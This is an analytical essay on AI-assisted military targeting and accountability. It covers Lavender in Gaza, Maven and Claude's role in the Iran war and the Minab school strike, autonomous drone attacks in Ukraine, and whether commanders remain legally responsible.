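Asking for a person's judgment before showing them the machine's is promising, but everyone in the aircraft experiments worked this way, so the results do not show how much it helped. They may well understate the automation bias of operators who see the machine's answer first. Because participants gave their own judgment first, they also could not miss a target by waiting for an alert that never came.

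A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 40% of the machine's bad recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If both rely on the same misleading display, they may miss the same 40%, and their agreement will make those recommendations look safer than they are. The second reviewer should work from different data where possible, and should not know what the machine or the first reviewer concluded.

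## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces already use decision-support systems in war, and the officer who approves a target often works from the same data as the software that proposed it. Most of the argument over whether this is safe is about two cases. Israeli intelligence officers described a program that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In Iran, the United States used the Maven system to plan thousands of strikes, and on the first day of the war a missile that US officials believe was American destroyed a primary school. People chose to fire in both cases, so the weapons were not autonomous, and the dispute is about how much those people knew.

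### From data to a target list

A decision-support system takes in satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted calls, informants' reports and old files. It must link the records that concern the same person or object, since a phone number, a photograph of a house and a name in a report are of little use until they are connected to one man. The software can then score or label each candidate target, rank the candidates, and match each one to a weapon, an aircraft and a time. The approving officer typically sees a location, a category, a picture and an estimate of civilian harm.

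People also make decisions earlier in the process, when they choose the data, set the score above which a name goes on the list and decide what kinds of building count as military. Each of these choices can affect thousands of targets, while an officer approving a strike usually affects one. In a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, Brian Hudson points out that software can determine the order of a target list and hide some facts. An officer can reject a bad target but cannot consider facts that the software does not show.

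How long staff can study a target depends on whether it is deliberate, meaning that they chose it in advance, or turned up during the fighting. They can study a deliberate target for years, but may have only minutes for a truck that has just left a missile site.

### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

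The officers said that staff checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then let units rely on the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Israeli forces often bombed the people on the list at home, and the officers said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

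The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

In both accounts, software combined information and an analyst looked at the result. They differ on whether the software scored people and how much the analyst did before approving a name.

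If the officers' figures are right, the basic arithmetic is short:

People wrongly marked: 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

Time to review every name: 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

Ten analysts working eight hours a day could review the whole list in less than three days, but they would need about 77 days if they spent ten minutes on each name. An army that wanted thousands of targets in the first weeks of a war would have to hire many more analysts, accept a shorter list or cut the time per name.

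The 10% is the share of the list that was wrong, not the chance that Lavender would mark any given civilian, which must have been far lower. Gaza had roughly a million adults, and if Lavender had marked a tenth of the civilians among them, the list would have been about three and a half times as long. Wrongly marking 3,700 people out of a million is an error rate of less than 0.4%. The same arithmetic applies to Patriot's false alarms.

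The estimate is also rough. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people. The error rate may also vary with score. If 4% of the 20,000 highest-scoring names were wrong and 17% of the other 17,000, there would be 800 + 2,890 = 3,690 errors. That is still about 10% overall, but a lower-scoring name would be about four times as likely to be a mistake. Lowering the threshold to get more targets adds more of these lower-scoring names.

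Checking whether a target is a man would catch women the software had marked by mistake, but not civilian men. The reported review would therefore have removed very few of the 3,700 errors, however carefully the analysts did it.

This evidence does not show how many people died. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked, and no independent expert has examined Lavender. The officers are anonymous, and the 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own practice. It is also unclear whom the staff counted as correctly marked, which matters because a police officer or clerk employed by Hamas may have ties to it without being a lawful target. Hudson notes Human Rights Watch's warning that Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates.

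The officers also described a policy, set by people, of accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. That policy would have put families in danger even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to make software find objects in drone video. Its accuracy was mediocre for a long time. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. That year US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped identify targets for a set of air strikes. It was the first such public statement about individual American strikes, according to Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. The strikes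 reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

Besides recognising objects, Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes how staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. This reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

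Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within Maven. Albergotti describes a fairly modest role in which Claude scanned and summarised documents, while Maven suggested targets and helped rank them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two may be describing the same work, since a summary of the evidence about a site can easily become a recommendation to strike it. The difference matters for anyone trying to trace an error, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic, by then in a public dispute over military uses of Claude, has published a record that would settle the question. A Centcom spokesperson said only that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

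The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month the total was 13,000. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and one every three minutes and 20 seconds over the month.

The value of this speed is doubtful. By July, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and keeping the Strait of Hormuz nearly closed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven was built to help strike more targets, and it seems to have done so, but it could not determine whether striking them would end the war.

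### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The building once belonged to the base but was fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

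US intelligence still listed the school building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry and, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

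The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The United States had similar trouble in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some of its target data was 10 or 20 years old.

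Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school could be found online, through a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Planners used images that were seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites.

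Several reviews, which Albergotti describes, should have given people a chance to notice. The base would have been a deliberate target on a list that Centcom maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did in this case. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It isn't publicly known whether Centcom skipped it.

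Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. Staff at the school began calling parents at around 10, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and state media announced at 10.15 that schools across the country were closing. Many children were still waiting to go home when the school was hit. The provincial governor put the strike at 10.45, but a teacher who survived and an Iranian newspaper put it between 11.16 and 11.20.

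At least two missiles hit the school, according to Airwars (2026), and other accounts give three. ProPublica reports that the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault, according to Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026). On the same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school had been on an American target list, which would mean that the missile hit its intended target.

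The death toll varies with the source and the date.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 11 March | At least 165 | No figure |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 11 March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated 8 October | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |

The later, lower figures are more reliable because they are based on lists of names. Rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. Iranian officials had long given a total of 168, which the prosecutor reduced to 156 after DNA tests. The revised total includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars compiled its own list from many sources and could not independently confirm a few of the prosecutor's names. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys on the ground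 floor and girls above, though many reports call it a girls' school.

### An investigation nobody has published

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom has held it since, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In late June, President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the US was responsible.

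In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had put off ordering a standard intelligence review. This is a serious gap because the most important unanswered question is why the 2019 note reached nobody, which is an intelligence failure. Kaine's letter asked what procedures analysts have for raising a concern about a target and what happens once they do, and it requested answers by 14 August.

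Senators have written a defence bill that would withhold much of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until Congress gets the unredacted findings of the Minab school report, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. It adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. By 26 November, the Pentagon had still released nothing. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility within a month.

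Everything the public knows about the inquiry's findings comes from officials talking to reporters, mostly anonymously. They have described an outdated record, a note that did not circulate and a review process that failed to catch the mistake. One official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. No published account establishes that Maven or Claude proposed the school, ranked it or summarised its file. O'Connor cites news reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence, but those reports do not specify what the AI did. Critics have had to infer its role from Maven's help in planning the first day's strikes, one of which hit the school.

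### Who or what was to blame

The simplest explanation is that people made the mistake. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the analysts who compile target lists. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof places the strike alongside two earlier ones that did not require a language model: the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul strike. The military called each of them tragic.

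Official disclosures mostly support this reading. The false entry predated the Claude models and survived because people did not correct it. But "human error" suggests that somebody had the right information and used it badly. In 2019, one person noticed the change and recorded it, but the commanders who could have removed the building from the list apparently never saw the note. The fault was in how the institution shared information, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify such faults even when it did not create them.

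Speed is the usual way in which AI is said to do that. Feldstein says operators have an exceedingly short time to review the intelligence on each target. A calculation with invented staffing shows how quickly the time goes. Suppose 50 reviewers work 12 hours a day for the two days before a campaign begins:

50 × 12 × 2 = 1,200 hours of review

With 1,000 targets, each gets 72 minutes of checking. If better planning software lets the force prepare 3,000 targets for the same two days, each gets 24 minutes. Nobody has decided to check less carefully, but there is less time for each target because the software sped up planning and not verification.

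Speed is a better explanation for later strikes than for this one, though. The school was a fixed building that had been on file for years, and staff had revalidated it repeatedly, at least sometimes in peacetime. The pictures on file were seven years old, so more time would probably have helped only if a reviewer had used it to get a new image or search the internet. The rush to prepare 1,000 targets may well have discouraged reviewers from doing so, but no official has said that it did.

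A third possible explanation is that the Pentagon cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that this stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Staff working on civilian harm fell by about 90% across the military, according to ProPublica, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one before Centcom refilled a handful of posts.

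The cuts cannot fully explain the strike, because some of the failures came before them. The analyst's note was lost in 2019, years before the office existed, and Bryant says the no-strike list was already out of date when he worked there. The cuts did remove people whose job was to find such errors, but it is unknown whether those people would have checked one building in Minab by February 2026. The cuts and the military's neglect of targeting as a career are easier to blame for the general level of risk than for this strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

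### AI as the remedy

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from the critics and want more AI. Software could compare every entry in the target database with recent images and public maps, and flag mismatches for a person to examine. This is a much easier task than judging whether a man is a militant, and the economics are favourable. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 entries are really schools, clinics or other protected sites. A checker that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce:

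Protected sites flagged: 20 × 0.9 = 18

False flags: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

More than nine in ten flags are false, a higher rate than in the Patriot example. But a mistaken flag here delays an attack on a building, whereas a Patriot's false alarm could kill a pilot. One analyst spending half an hour on each flag could check all 218 in about 109 hours, or less than three weeks of work. Given the benefit, it is hard to see why the military had not already done this.

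The software still misses two protected sites in this example, and reviewers may pay less attention to entries it has passed. Public maps contain mistakes, and some places have no online presence. The software also needs access to the right data. Claude could not have summarised the 2019 note if the tool that held it had no connection to Maven, and a system that reads only MIDB would repeat its errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

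### Why approval is not verification

An officer can approve a target for attack based on the information provided without verifying it, that is, without looking for evidence that could show the information is wrong. The design of many target lists encourages this, because the officer sees a finished package and would have to leave the program to look for anything else.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If reviewers check each target only against the database it came from, everything will match and they will miss all ten errors. Second and third rounds of the same review will miss them too, but the file will have three approvals and look more trustworthy. A single check against recent photographs that show eight of the ten changes would leave only two errors. Repeated revalidation may have put the school in Minab at greater risk in this way, because each review gave the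 next reviewer another reason to think the question was settled.

This failure differs from automation bias. The laboratory experiments tested whether people notice bad advice when they have something to check it against. An officer who rejected half of Maven's proposals on instinct would not have shown automation bias, but would still have had no particular reason to reject this one. Better training would not have helped much unless it taught officers to ask how old the pictures were.

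The Minab strike did not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because children had been at the target for more than ten years and the system did not register them. Their tracing condition is also hard to satisfy, because the analyst who knew that the site had changed had no authority over the strike, and the commander with that authority was unaware of the change.

The law requires attackers to verify targets only as far as is feasible, and a crew under missile attack can do little checking. Centcom's planners were not under attack when they prepared the first day's strikes. They could choose the date and the number of targets, so they could also have chosen how long to spend on each. If a commander makes verification infeasible by approving more targets than the staff can check, infeasibility seems a weak excuse for skipping it.

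Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results after a strike, because a force that does not look for its mistakes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. According to the Associated Press, the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. American and Israeli forces hit about 12,000 more targets in the following month. It isn't publicly known whether anyone checked before those strikes how many of the other entries were as old as the one for Minab.

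## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose the picture from the drone seconds before impact. Russia and Ukraine have both responded with software that lets a drone finish an attack on its own. In two reported cases, people died in attacks in which nobody had chosen the individual target.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by radio while watching through the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio link with noise. Jamming works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the defenders, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (10,000 / 200)² = 2,500 times as strong as the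 pilot's. Real equipment narrows that gap.

If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses the link to its pilot 300 metres from a truck, it flies the last 10 seconds without guidance. If the truck is moving at 10 metres per second, it travels 100 metres in that time, and the drone will miss unless it can follow the truck by itself. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reported in 2024 that Ukrainian forces had begun using computer vision for this purpose. A year later, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine said that AI had taken over from pilots when the signal dropped during an attack on Russian aircraft.

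Besides using autonomy, both armies counter jamming by flying drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio noise cannot affect and which leave the pilot in control until impact. But a cable limits the range and can snag, and every drone still needs a skilled pilot. Targeting software also reduces the need for skill. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, cites a figure that assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. Armies would therefore probably want more autonomy even without jamming.

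### Three steps away from the pilot

The smallest step towards autonomy is for the drone to follow a target that a pilot has already chosen. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. Under the US directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. A person has looked at the target and decided to attack it, but the software can still switch to a different truck if, for example, smoke hides the first. Russian developers announced serial production of one such drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry reported a trial of automatic final guidance against moving ground targets. Six of the seven manufacturers passed and received a purchase recommendation (Шподарева, 2026, *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*).

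A larger step is to send the drone to search for a class of target, such as tanks or fuel trucks. The operator chooses the class and the search area, and the software selects the individual vehicle. Because the software learned the class from labelled pictures, it can recognise a fuel truck but cannot determine whether the fuel is for soldiers or civilians. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, who examines captured drones for Ukraine's defence forces, displayed a Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own. Ukraine has comparable drones. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can pick out a target and attack it with or without a pilot.

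The last step is to let the drone attack anything it detects inside an area. Hitting a bus would then not count as a malfunction, as it would for a drone programmed to attack only tanks.

Only the first of these steps is common. In August 2026, both sides still used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had picked, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). But *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

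### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) disclosed a test from about two years earlier, based on an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. Ten quadcopters took off towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), they flew several kilometres to a designated area, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched and attacked without any link to a person. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy said the test had killed "a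 couple of soldiers" and destroyed "one truck".

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako thinks it is unlikely to do so (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomy, so he has a commercial reason to advertise what they can do. However, he was speaking at an event hosted by Ukraine's own embassy and describing something that Ukraine's current rules prohibit, so it seems less likely that he invented the test. The date is also unclear. Mako puts the test in mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was mostly in 2023.

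Nobody watched the attack, because the drones sent back no video. A later flight could find bodies, but could hardly establish whether the soldiers had been fighting, lying wounded or trying to surrender when the drones reached them. Two soldiers and a truck could account for three of the ten drones. The others may have found nothing, or hit something that the drone pilots didn't notice.

According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. This is more plausible than Mako's claim that Ukraine prohibits AI at that stage, which cannot be literally true because the defence ministry has recommended buying AI guidance for it. Other officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules.

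One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test showed that drones fight better with people in the loop. Ukraine might well have repeated a very successful test. But its own ban or fear of a reaction abroad would explain equally well why it ran only one, and according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukrainian forces are now testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks.

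The Bakhmut test may not have been the first of its kind, since the disputed UN report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya describes a possible earlier case. The Kargu-2's manufacturer denies that the drones acted autonomously there, whereas a manufacturer on the side that launched the drones at Bakhmut says that they did. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) quotes an August 2026 warning from the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people, but if Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine had already let them do so about two years earlier.

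### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been flying without an operator.

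By their account, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was to pick the final target. The Insider reports that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it crashed into a wall.

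There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones in the attack. They had cameras but no antennas, and a camera that cannot transmit its images is useful mainly to an onboard computer. The drones flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.

A drone without an operator may simply be flying to a set of coordinates, so showing that its software chose targets requires more evidence. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of Molniya drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. But the model is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses. The computer's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted, provided better evidence. It held pictures of the terrain, for keeping the drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

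These findings come from one side in the war. The Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. It is unknown whether that drone had selected a target before it crashed. If it hadn't, the deaths resulted from poor navigation, and an older drone on autopilot could have hit the same wall. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building or turned away on seeing people, but a pilot ordered to blow up a gas station might have flown on.

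"Fully autonomous" is also a less certain description here than at Bakhmut. If the drone would attack only the tanks at the gas station its operators had selected, one could argue that the operators had chosen a specific target group and the software only chose where to hit it. Under the US directive, the drone would then be semi-autonomous. If it would attack any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones on the city since May.

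### Freelancers with a coding assistant

A state no longer needs a large laboratory to try to develop this kind of software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a small Russian team, probably freelancers, who had used the company's Claude models since mid-May to write code for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the software to select targets from classes that included "person" and to set off the explosive without human involvement.

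The developers trained their image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and sorted its targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian equipment on the friendly list. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians. A system with only those two labels must either ignore a farmer or misclassify the farmer as one or the other. By choosing the labels, a few programmers made a decision about who may be killed, long before any commander was involved.

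Anthropic found that the team had run the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but it reported no flight with a weapon. It could not verify the developers' claim that they had money from Russia's defence ministry and two state research funds, and it concluded that they were not a state body. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had done only ordinary freelance work, as The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) also notes. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the ban did not erase code that the team had already saved on its own machines.

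### What control remains once the link is gone

Nobody can correct a drone that has lost contact, but before launch people can limit what it attacks, where, for how long and how many times. States have discussed writing such limits into a treaty. The two incidents are a useful test of how much these limits would achieve.

| Limit | Bakhmut test | Zaporizhzhia strike |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A designated zone near the front | One gas station in a city |
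| Time | None disclosed, though batteries impose one | None disclosed |
| Type of target | Apparently anything the software detected | Objects such as propane tanks |
| Number | Ten drones | About six in the group, with further waves |

A limit on area protects civilians only if few of them are in the area. Suppose a drone searches for military trucks at 15 metres per second and can see a strip 100 metres wide. In ten minutes it covers

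15 × 100 × 600 = 900,000 square metres, or 0.9 square km

If it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 20 for a military one, the number of mistakes to expect is the area searched, times the civilian vehicles per square km, times the error rate:

- nearly deserted farmland with 2 vehicles per square km: 0.9 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.09
- a city with 200 vehicles per square km: 0.9 × 200 × 0.05 = 9

The software is the same in both places, but in the city it would almost certainly attack the wrong vehicle unless it found a military truck first. The front near Bakhmut was closer to the first case. At Zaporizhzhia, the limit kept the attack within a small area, but civilians buy fuel there.

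The drone must also know where it is to stay within a limit on area. Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the pilot's link, so the interference that makes autonomy attractive can also undermine this limit. One way around this is to recognise the terrain from stored pictures, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did, although this did not get it past the building.

A time limit matters because a commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose reconnaissance finds no civilians, and one civilian car enters the area every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8% in the next ten minutes, but 63% in the next two hours. AFP's experts also count landmines as autonomous weapons in a sense, but small quadcopters have an advantage over them here because a quadcopter's battery soon runs out. Neither incident has a published time limit, so it is hard to know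 whether anyone set one. The explosive may also remain after the search ends. Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and lay largely intact.

The two incidents differ most in how the type of target was limited. If a drone attacks everything it detects, its error rate for civilian vehicles is 100%. In the farmland example, the expected number of civilian vehicles it would attack rises from 0.09 to 1.8, although a drone that destroys itself can hit only one. Kokhanovskyy describes nothing at Bakhmut that would have spared a medic or a soldier with raised hands. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a much narrower list of targets, but this did not protect the three people who died, because a list controls what the drone aims at and not who is near the explosion. Any such list also depends on proof that the software recognises what it is meant to, which is hard to get.

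The number of drones limits the number of attacks, since ten drones that destroy themselves on impact can make at most ten. It doesn't limit the number of deaths in the same way, as a single explosion killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Copies of the same software also don't make independent mistakes, so a fault that makes one drone hit a wall may make the others do the same. Limiting the number of drones is most useful if it forces a pause between attacks. A commander could launch one drone, send a piloted one to see what it hit, and only then launch more. The Ukrainians apparently inspected the results after all ten drones had attacked. The Russians sent their drones in waves, which would have given them time to inspect the results between attacks, but it is unknown whether they did.

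These limits give a commander real control, but only until launch, like a gunner's control over a shell. After launch, the commander can't exercise judgment or carry out the legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be aimed at civilians. That duty matters more when the commander knows little about the area.

### Does the commander stay responsible?

The military lawyer Michael Schmitt has argued since 2013 that existing law covers autonomous weapons. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) summarizes this position as the view that people who deploy an autonomous weapon are accountable for what it does, including for the precautions they took beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees and thinks it is becoming harder for courts to convict anyone for the harm these weapons do.

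The argument is roughly that international criminal law punishes people for what they intended, and ties that intent to a particular attack. Once a drone is jammed, only what its operators did before launch can count against them. They never saw the eventual target, because they gave the software a category of target rather than a specific object. Machine-learning software can also behave in ways its designers did not foresee. So a commander who did not see and could not have foreseen that a drone would kill the wrong people is unlikely to be prosecuted, even if the attack broke the law.

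A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no one intended the result, so Russia is responsible for what happened in Zaporizhzhia. The responsibility gap concerns individuals, because the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused either meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

The farmland example shows how this could let people escape blame. A single launch there has about a 9% chance of a mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle, so a commander can truthfully say that they did not expect one. But a hundred launches would produce about nine such attacks, so whoever approves the whole campaign can be practically certain that it will hit civilians. If a court examines each launch separately, it may never find anyone who knew that civilians would be hit.

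The two incidents, however, support Schmitt more than Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths at Zaporizhzhia, and points out that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. But they also selected a gas station in a city. Anyone who tries to blow up propane tanks there should expect to kill bystanders, whether a person or software steers the drone. Whether the station was a lawful target and whether the likely harm was excessive are questions about a decision people made before launch. If the drones at Bakhmut had killed a surrendering man, his death would have followed directly from the order to attack everything.

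The gap is more convincing in a case that nobody has yet reported, in which a commander picks an empty area and a narrow class of target, engineers test the software properly, and the drone still attacks a bus and nobody can work out why. The law already tolerates some accidents, such as a bomb that goes astray because a fin breaks. Investigators can usually find a broken fin and make the manufacturer fix it. With a trained classifier, they may be unable to find what went wrong, so the same accident can happen again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would require somebody who understood beforehand how the software could fail and accepted responsibility for using it anyway.

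Castellanos-Jankiewicz also claims more broadly that people at war have handed over so much of their thinking to machines that the soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming a legal fiction. That goes too far for these two cases, in which people decided where to send the drones and which mode to use.

The proposed remedy is a treaty that would bind states and make the companies that build these weapons liable. Liability is reasonable for a firm that sells targeting software to an army, but it is harder to apply to the suppliers in the Russian cases. Nvidia denies selling the computers in Russia and says it cannot track what resellers do with them, and the freelancers who used Claude hid their locations.

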